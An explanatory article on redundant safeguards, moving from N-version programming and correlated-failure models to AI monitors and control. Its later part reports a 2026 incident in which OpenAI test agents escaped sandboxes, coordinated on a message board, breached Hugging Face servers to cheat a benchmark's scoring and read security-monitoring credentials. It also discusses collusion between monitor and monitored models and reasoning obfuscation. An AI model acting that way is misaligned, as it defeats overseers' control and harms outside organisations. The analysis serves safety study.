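| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 89% |

Program 20 was correct in 99.9% of all tests, but it failed every time program 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backstop for program 8. Program 22 had the worst record of the 27 programs, but it would have covered nearly 90% of program 8's failures. Someone choosing between the two by failure rate alone would have picked program 20.

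About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer's precision is limited. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the vertex can be either between the other two points or at one end. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical methods and geometry, and found no sign that an unclear specification had caused the shared faults. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

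Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote objections from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. The critics argued that the experiment was small, the students worked without a strict development process, and 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Avizienis conjectured that his own, more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In an experiment at his university, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

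Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults was the wrong measure. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so only a statistical test of the failures can show whether the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the Los Angeles group had run such a test. They also pointed out that their own programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates.

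A later study gives this reply more weight. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* came from a NASA-led project in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a method closer to the one Avizienis recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, the study also found that failures were not independent. Knight worked at one of the four universities, the University of Virginia, so the study was not a wholly separate check, but the group also included one of the critics, John Kelly.

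The critics had a better case when they argued that the method was still useful. Knight and Leveson never claimed it was worthless, and their own data show a large benefit. A single program failed in 0.07% of tests on average, while a group of three failed in about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. In the NASA programs, the improvement was about thirtyfold. But if the programs in the 1986 experiment had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed about once in a million tests instead of about 40 times.

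Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when a system must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases, an engineer would need about three billion tests without a joint failure.

For decades, people wrote several versions of the same program mostly for safety-critical systems, because of the cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many versions again, though versions from one model may well share its mistakes.

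### Some situations are hard for every safeguard

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains how programs written separately can fail together. Its main idea, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe it in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, is that some situations are more difficult than others. If one program fails, the situation is more likely to be a difficult one, so another program is more likely to fail too. This can happen even if the programs share no code or equipment.

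Suppose that 90% of the situations a safeguard meets are easy and 10% are hard. Each of two safeguards fails in 1% of the easy situations and 91% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

Each safeguard therefore fails 10% of the time. If the two were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. The model assumes that they are independent within any one situation, so the correct calculation multiplies their failure rates separately for easy and hard situations:

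0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

The backstop succeeds 90% of the time on its own, but adding it to the other safeguard cuts the failure rate only from 10% to 8.3%, the share of situations in which both fail.

The backstop does so badly because the situations that reach it are unrepresentative. Hard situations are only a tenth of the total, but they make up 91% of those in which the primary safeguard fails. The backstop fails in 91% of these hard situations, so when the primary safeguard fails, the backstop also fails about 83% of the time.

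In general, if θ is the chance that a safeguard fails in a particular situation, then for two safeguards that find the same situations hard:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is zero only if all situations are equally hard, and then multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the correct joint failure rate. Otherwise, the joint failure rate is higher than that product.

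Adding more safeguards of the same kind only slowly lowers the chance that all of them fail. Ten of them would still all fail in 3.9% of situations, compared with one in ten billion for Dung and Mai's ten independent techniques.

Tests can miss this problem. If a developer tested both safeguards only in easy situations, each would fail 1% of the time, and they would fail together in just 0.01% of tests. The developer could correctly conclude that the failures were independent in those tests, but in real use the safeguards would fail together more than 800 times as often.

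### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to safeguards that don't find the same situations hard. Littlewood and Rushby give their result, which has this form:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for safeguard A also tend to be hard for safeguard B. If they tend to be easy for B instead, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than independence would imply.

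The earlier example can show how much this matters if we change only the overlap between the safeguards' hard situations. For each safeguard, 10% of situations are still hard, and it fails in 91% of those and 1% of the rest.

| Share of one safeguard's hard situations that are also hard for the other | Both fail | Conditional failure probability of the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 83% |
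| Half | 4.2% | 42% |
| A tenth, as chance alone would give | 1% | 10% |
| None | 0.19% | 1.9% |

If the safeguards' weaknesses don't overlap, 80% of situations are easy for both, 10% are hard only for A, and 10% are hard only for B. The joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or 0.19%. This is about a fifth of the rate for independent safeguards and less than a fortieth of the rate for safeguards with the same weaknesses, even though the individual safeguards are no more reliable.

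Nuclear engineers try to keep protection systems from failing together by basing them on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. An accident that is hard to recognise from the temperature may be obvious from the pressure. In AI, a classifier reads text while a network restriction limits the connections a machine can make, so a misleading sentence that gets past the classifier has no effect on the network restriction. Both could still fail if one administrator's account controlled them.

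Two safeguards are technically independent if they share no component, data, model or weakness that would make them fail together. Using separate teams and computers can reduce shared components, but it does little about shared weaknesses. To find those, a developer would need to identify the situations each safeguard handles poorly and check whether any are the same.

Experience in aviation is somewhat encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus aircraft had a very long service record with diverse flight control software, apparently without a critical failure where the manufacturer had used diversity. They add that such evidence takes years of operation to gather and still does not readily give a reliability figure for a particular system. In a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 off Australia, the software that filtered a sensor's readings used a poor algorithm and had no diverse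 backup. Different programs offer little protection if they all receive the same wrong reading.

### A simple backstop behind a complex safeguard

The covariance is hard to measure, but Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement in which an engineer doesn't need to know it. They pair a complex primary safeguard, which will certainly fail sometimes, with a backstop they call "possibly perfect", meaning it is so simple that it may have no design faults.

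Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system uses fixed wiring, does much less, and does not depend on software to work correctly.

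Both systems can fail on the same demand only if the primary fails and the secondary has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a secondary system with any fault at all will fail every time the primary does. This gives an upper limit:

P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(backstop has a fault)

Multiplying the primary's failure rate by the probability that the backstop has a fault is justified, although multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not be. The backstop either has a fault or does not, and that stays the same every time it is needed. A primary failure may mean that the situation is hard, but it does not change whether the backstop has a fault. Hard situations therefore cannot create the dependence found in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

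If the primary safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors put the chance of a fault in the backstop at 1%, the limit is one joint failure in 100,000 demands. This limit reflects the assessors' uncertainty about the backstop, which has a 99% chance of always working and a 1% chance of failing whenever the plant needs it.

The result depends on several assumptions. The two systems must share almost nothing, not even sensors or the mechanism that combines their decisions. The engineers must also have correctly identified what the systems should prevent, because a backstop that perfectly prevents the wrong event gives no protection. The calculation leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers would have to add. If a test ever reveals a fault in the backstop, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the engineers have to replace it.

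The assessors' own knowledge presents a further problem. If they see the primary fail in testing, they may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements, and that the backstop's designers did too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, return to this difficulty in later work. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by setting aside a probability, C, that some common fault defeats both systems:

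P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(primary fails) × P(backstop has a fault)

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. In Britain's civil nuclear industry, this is also the lowest probability that assessors are advised to claim for common-cause faults. In the example, adding C doubles the limit to about two joint failures in 100,000 demands. Making a fault in the backstop ten times less likely would then lower the limit only to about 1.1 in 100,000, because C would account for most of the remaining risk.

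An AI shutdown is often less simple than it looks. The switch that cuts off a machine may be easy to check, but a large AI model may decide when to use it. Littlewood and Rushby's argument applies to the whole backstop, including detection, so a simple switch triggered by a complex monitor does not qualify. A fixed rule would come closer to qualifying, such as one that disconnects a machine as soon as it contacts an address outside an approved list. Engineers could examine such a rule thoroughly, but it would protect only against harms that involve contacting an unapproved address.

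### Opponents who choose the situation

All these models treat demands as a random sample of situations. Earthquakes occur regardless of which generator is weakest, but a person attacking an AI system will look for the request that its safeguards handle worst. An AI agent that keeps trying different ways to complete a task can have the same effect without hostile intent, since it may stop only when it finds a route that no safeguard blocks.

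If the same 10% of situations are hard for both safeguards, they fail together in 8.3% of random situations. An opponent who knows which situations are hard can use only those. Each safeguard then fails in 91% of attempts, and both fail in about 83% (0.91 × 0.91).

An opponent can do just as well when the hard situations overlap only by chance. Both safeguards then fail together in 1% of random situations, the rate independence predicts. But 1% of all situations are hard for both, and an opponent who finds these still succeeds in 83% of attempts. Safeguards that are independent on average can therefore give very little protection against someone who can search for these situations.

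If no situation is hard for both safeguards, the opponent does best in one that is hard for one safeguard and easy for the other, where 0.91% of attempts succeed. That is a large improvement, but 100 independent attempts would still have about a 60% chance of at least one success. The remaining protection then depends on whether the developer notices the repeated attempts and stops them.

A possibly perfect backstop protects better against an opponent, because if it has no faults, there is no situation in which the opponent can make it fail. In the Sizewell example, an opponent who could defeat the primary safeguard every time would raise the chance of harm from one in 100,000 to at most one in 100, which is the chance that the backstop has a fault. More attempts would not raise the chance of harm above that limit.

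*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI with the UK AI Security Institute, found that layered defences protect considerably less against someone who attacks the layers one at a time. A developer will therefore overestimate its safeguards if it tests them only on ordinary traffic, or if it tests each one alone and multiplies the results. The tests have to include people trying to defeat the whole system.

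## Can one AI system serve as the backstop for another?

An AI model can act as the detector in a backstop by raising an alert when another model does something dangerous. Its value depends on whether it detects the cases where the other model's safeguards have failed. Developers often choose a monitor from the same family as the model it checks, so the two are likely to share weaknesses.

### Why developers use AI models as monitors

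The main reason to use one AI system as the backstop for another is the volume of text to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one search of Anthropic's records. A person who spent a minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in eleven months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models.

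An agent can also issue many commands while a person reads one, so a human reviewer either delays the agent or falls behind. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes how users review commands from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code usually asks its user to approve any command that isn't on a pre-approved list, but nearly all the commands are harmless, so users grow less careful and their review is weak. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

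Anthropic therefore has an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, check the agent's work. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands, and each time it examines the whole sequence of actions so far. It raises about 10,000 flags a week. At five minutes per flag, people would need more than 800 hours a week to check them all, so another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discards common false alarms and summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

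These later stages cannot catch an attack that Opus 4.5 missed, and they can dismiss a genuine alert. The system also reviews records of what the agent has already done, so it can only stop harm that is still in progress when somebody responds.

### What the two models may share

A monitor and the model it checks may have learned from the same data, so a type of attack missing from that data may be unfamiliar to both. Their developer may also have trained them by the same method. If the people or models rating their answers during training consistently overlooked one kind of bad behaviour, neither model would have learned to treat it as bad. The two may even share a base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, before the developer shapes its behaviour. Many monitors also rely on the written reasoning of the model they check, so the quality of their evidence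 depends on that model.

Anthropic's use of Opus 4.5 to monitor Opus 4.6 shows the difficulty of using one AI system as a backstop for another. The company cites Opus 4.5's good behavior in wide use as evidence that Opus 4.6 is safe, because it considers the two models "sufficiently similar" in training and capabilities. But the more alike the models are, the more likely they are to share blind spots. The similarity makes the primary safeguard seem less likely to fail, but it also makes the monitor less useful if that safeguard does fail.

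Shared training could also give both models the same unwanted goal. The monitor might then detect an attack but not report it, which researchers call collusion. Anthropic trusts the models it uses as evaluators mainly because people have spent dozens of hours reviewing their output.

Even the evidence about two safeguards can overlap. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, separately estimates the chance that the model will attempt something harmful and the chance that an attempt will succeed, which is the right structure for judging a backstop. But both estimates rely partly on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If the model is better at hiding than those tests suggest, Anthropic will have underestimated both probabilities.

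### The case for many imperfect checks

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes the optimistic case. Its author doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given training run will produce a safe model, and so argues that developers should focus on catching misaligned models and trying again.

A developer following this plan trains a model and audits it, for instance by examining its internal activity and testing its behaviour in unusual settings. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and retrains. If the model passes, the developer deploys it gradually and monitors it. A new warning sign restarts the process.

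The author accepts that no single check will be reliable enough, but expects about six "largely-independent lines of defense" to catch any misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability. The essay does not extend this claim to systems that reason far better than people.

The protection that several checks provide together depends heavily on how independent their misses are. If each of six checks misses half of all misaligned models and the misses are independent, 1.6% of misaligned models get past all six. If each check still misses half, but a tenth of misaligned models have some trait that defeats every check and the misses are otherwise independent, about 10.7% get through, nearly seven times as many.

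Repeated retraining adds another problem, which the essay acknowledges. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may end up with one that evades the checks. If q is the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model, and m is the chance that such a model gets past every check, then:

P(misaligned | passes) = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

This assumes that aligned models always pass and that each attempt is an independent draw. The table uses the two values of m from the example above.

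| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Accepted model is misaligned, if checks are independent | Accepted model is misaligned, if checks share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 99% | 61% | 91% |

The formula does not include the number of attempts, but a long run of failures suggests that training usually goes wrong and that the developer's case is closer to the bottom row. The risk could be even higher if the changes made after each failure teach the model to avoid the checks. The essay's author thinks that excellent versions of all the checks might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three checks could fail after a handful.

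In support of the plan, the author writes that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flaw that no test can detect may not be noticed until it causes visible harm. The essay also proposes a more demanding test, in which researchers who know all the checks train a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the developer has found a gap, but if they fail, the reassurance is limited because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

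### Seven training techniques and seven ways to fail

In a paper first released in October 2025, Dung and Mai asked whether the main proposals for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven techniques:

- Human feedback: the reward training described earlier, with people rating the answers.
- AI feedback: the same training, with another AI model doing the rating.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a more capable model learns from the judgements of a less capable supervisor.
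- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

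Dung and Mai judged each technique against seven conditions. In the table, "Yes" means that the technique could fail under that condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
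| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task leads to broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
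| Training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses. Human feedback has five of them but does not have the sixth, collusion, because no AI system does the rating. A developer would therefore gain little from combining all three, although they are relatively cheap and fit easily into current training methods.

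Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Representation engineering covers four of debate's five definite weaknesses, and debate can expose a model that is faking good behaviour. The fifth weakness definitely defeats both, and it also affects every other technique except Scientist AI. However, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that had used debate in training, so the pair's benefit is still theoretical.

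All the entries are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table do not always match. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists neither as a problem for it. The entries also don't show how likely each condition is, so adding them up does not give a conditional failure probability.

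Dung and Mai analyze methods of training a model and deliberately leave out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently. Their results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's essay, but they make its checks more important. The essay proposes training models largely with human and AI feedback. If both kinds of feedback fail together, they amount to little more than one primary safeguard, and the checks have to catch whatever gets past it. A monitor trained with the same techniques could fail under the same conditions.

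### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured the overlap between models' errors directly, mostly with exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each question that both models in a pair got wrong, they checked whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

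| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often one model fails when the other does. Suppose a monitor would itself fail half the questions that the monitored model gets wrong. If it gave the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those questions, it would approve 30% of the model's errors, compared with 17% if it chose among the wrong answers at random.

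Choosing a monitor from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. On HELM, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company were only about two percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer than two from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they were more than 13 points more likely to do so. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points, sharing a base architecture eight, and high accuracy five. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

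The same study simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because some applicants suit the job poorly, but the result shows how little extra layers can add when similar models make the decisions.

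Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models that mark other models' work. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One study had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study measured similarity as agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible. If two models would agree on 81% of answers by chance and actually agree on 90.5%, their similarity is 0.5.

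In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. In multiple-choice tests on the same material, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards the models most like itself.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that errors became more similar as capability rose, even between models from different developers. Joint failures can still become less common, because more capable models make fewer errors. If a model's error rate fell from 20% to 5% while the chance that its monitor missed an error rose from 40% to 60%, joint failures would fall from 8% to 3%, though the monitor would account for less of the protection.

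Neither study tested models on safety monitoring. The exam questions had known answers, and nobody was trying to deceive the judge. A monitor may also have an easier task than the agent, since it can detect that a command reaches a forbidden file without being able to do the agent's work. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The results justify testing for shared errors, but a developer cannot use the percentages as failure rates for its own monitor.

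### Running the same monitor again

A cheap way to add a second check is to run the same monitor twice, since a language model may respond differently each time. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time, half of them never, and the rest in only some runs.

That leaves 12 attacks that the monitoring caught in some runs but not others, so an average run must have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. If every run had the same independent chance of catching every attack, ten runs at even the lowest of these rates would together have caught about 37 of the 40, but the ten runs caught 20. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some situations are much harder than others.

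Even if an alert from any of the ten runs counts as a detection, half the attacks (20) go undetected. An eleventh run might have a small chance of catching one of them, but each extra run costs money and adds false alarms to a system that already raises thousands of flags a week. A less accurate monitor would add more protection than rerunning this one if it caught some of those 20 attacks.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives much better figures from an early pilot, in which the Opus 4.5 monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, 98% of 46 attacks from outside researchers, and all 42 in two smaller sets. Older models had generated some of this material, and Anthropic describes one set as simple. The pilot also left out the Sonnet 4.5 filter. If that filter wrongly discarded a fifth of genuine alerts, the 91% would fall to 73%. The gap between the pilot and the 40-attack test suggests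 that a monitor's detection rate means little without a description of the attacks.

### Relying on readable reasoning

Monitors work better when a model writes down its plans. Anthropic notes in the bumpers essay that readable reasoning would make several of the checks it proposes more effective, before and after release. OpenAI's alerts also rely on a monitor that reads chains of thought. If models stopped revealing their plans in writing, all these checks would weaken at the same time.

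Some evidence suggests that, for now, models need to write out their reasoning to carry out long plans. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on mathematics problems without letting it write out any working. It solved about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. With written reasoning, the model can handle many tasks that take a specialist hours, so a complicated scheme would probably leave traces in that reasoning. However, solving mathematics problems is different from carrying out sabotage, later models may be able to do more without writing, and a model can write reasoning that omits its real purpose. Anthropic reports rare cases of active obfuscation by earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

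An example shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose that in 5% of attacks the danger doesn't show in the written reasoning, so any monitor relying on that reasoning fails. In the other 95% of attacks, each monitor misses 10% of them.

| Safeguards | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One monitor that reads the reasoning | 14.5% |
| Two such monitors, otherwise independent | 6.0% |
| One such monitor and an equally reliable, independent check on something else | 2.1% |

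However good the two reading monitors become, together they can never miss fewer than 5% of attacks.

Training can also make a monitor's flags less reliable as evidence. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behaviour. Anthropic recently added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

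### Three ways to make the backstop different

A developer could use another company's model as the monitor. The two models would probably have less training data and fewer methods in common, and collusion would probably be harder. Yet Kim and colleagues' results show that being built by different companies is poor evidence that two models make different errors. The developer would need to test whether the outside model catches what its own safeguards miss. It would also have to either send its internal records to a competitor for the model to process or run a copy of the model on its own computers.

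Having each safeguard monitor a different kind of signal can separate them more effectively. One monitor might read the agent's reasoning while another tracks which files it opens and which machines it contacts. A third could examine the model's internal activity. If an agent gives a misleading explanation for copying a file, the second monitor could still detect the copying. But methods that seem different may still work in similar ways. Goel and colleagues cite research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later researchers found that the two worked in a similar way.

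A backstop differs most from an AI system when it doesn't use AI, as with a permission or a network limit. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, or parameters, which amount to several terabytes. At a limit of ten megabytes a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 56 hours, which would give staff time to act on an alert. The limit would work whether or not a monitor understood what was happening. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and its systems reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even if the requester has valid credentials.

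Such limits protect only against harms that cross a defined boundary. A model can write subtly flawed safety research, or hide a weakness in code it has permission to edit, without crossing one. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview's ordinary access gives it the opportunity for most of the harmful actions the company considered, so restricted access alone cannot rule out any of the company's main risk scenarios. To catch harms that cross no boundary, a developer still needs something that can judge the model's work, and because there is so much of it, the judge will often be another AI model.

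Developers also have to keep errors shared by AI models from going unnoticed in mechanical limits. If a model writes the code for a network rule and a similar model reviews it, both may overlook the same mistake. At Anthropic, people review changes to shared code, and Opus 4.5 also checks them for errors and security weaknesses. Where appropriate, the company adds automatic tests of fixed rules, such as a test that two machines still cannot exchange traffic if they are not supposed to. Such a test would reveal a broken rule even if every human and AI reviewer had missed the mistake.

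## What happened when AI developers' own backstops were called on?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the developer needed its backstop to work. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before anyone stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.

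### What OpenAI switched off for the test

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August 2026 that the agents ran without three safeguards: the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions that it gives its commercial agents, and the "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky commands before they run.

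The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with its normal safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release.

The remaining safeguard was isolation. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in supporting software, reached the internet, and set up a message board on a shared internal service.

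The test itself made this more likely. It included 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way, and OpenAI had given some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get.

OpenAI later tested the layers it had left out. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its commercial products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI checked. The exact figures may be unreliable because the company tested its own models after learning what had gone wrong. Still, the results suggest that switching off several layers together greatly increased how often the remaining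 safeguards were needed.

A test like this needs a stronger backstop than an ordinary product does. OpenAI's was weaker, because its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs.

### Almost eight weeks of warnings

Agents first used the shared service to reach the internet on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the agents' work continued.

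On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but OpenAI did not discover this until July.

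Late on 4 July, the service failed under the volume of agent activity. Responders investigated the outage and found that agents had taken control of the service. This time the responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They had a new message board later that day.

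The table places each event on the chain of detection, decision and effect.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Result for the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | Detection works, but no decision to stop follows |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the agents | Detection works, but staff decide not to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff shut down the service, repair it and resume testing | Detection and decision work, but the effect does not last |
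| 8 to 13 July | Agents return to the internet and attack Hugging Face | Detection fails |
| 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests after another alert | All three steps work, six days after the attack |

On 27 June, responders already understood much of what the agents were doing, so better detection would not have changed the outcome that day. A decision to stop then would have come two weeks before the breach, but OpenAI took 22 days to begin shutting ExploitGym down.

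The delay may also have made the next failure more likely. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI's later review found that the model's training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more common during one training run. Stopping sooner could have limited this training as well as the immediate danger.

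Restarting was a poor decision. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, that repairing one flaw is no longer enough if a system can return to the same dangerous state by another route. The model did this within two days of the July repairs. A backstop that stops an activity for a weekend gives little protection if staff restart the activity before they understand the cause of the problem.

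### How the attack ended

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents were trying to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

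OpenAI's backstop did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs finished early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face, the victim, applied the last effective safeguard when it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

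OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach after a separate alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said that its own investigation had found one of OpenAI's server addresses. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack, and said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

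Even this last response was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The secrets included credentials for sensors used by OpenAI's security monitoring, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also noted. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the next alert, which would make detection fail for the same reason as containment.

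Stopping the tests did not immediately stop every copy of the models involved, and OpenAI took nine days from its discovery to find them all. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its present chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because agents regained internet access about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first leaked internal data to them. A page one day before the leak could therefore have come as late as two days after the agents regained access.

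METR's findings support the claim in one respect. Agents often wrote openly about cheating and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They tried to hide their actions from the automatic scorer but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which would have given a monitor plenty of evidence.

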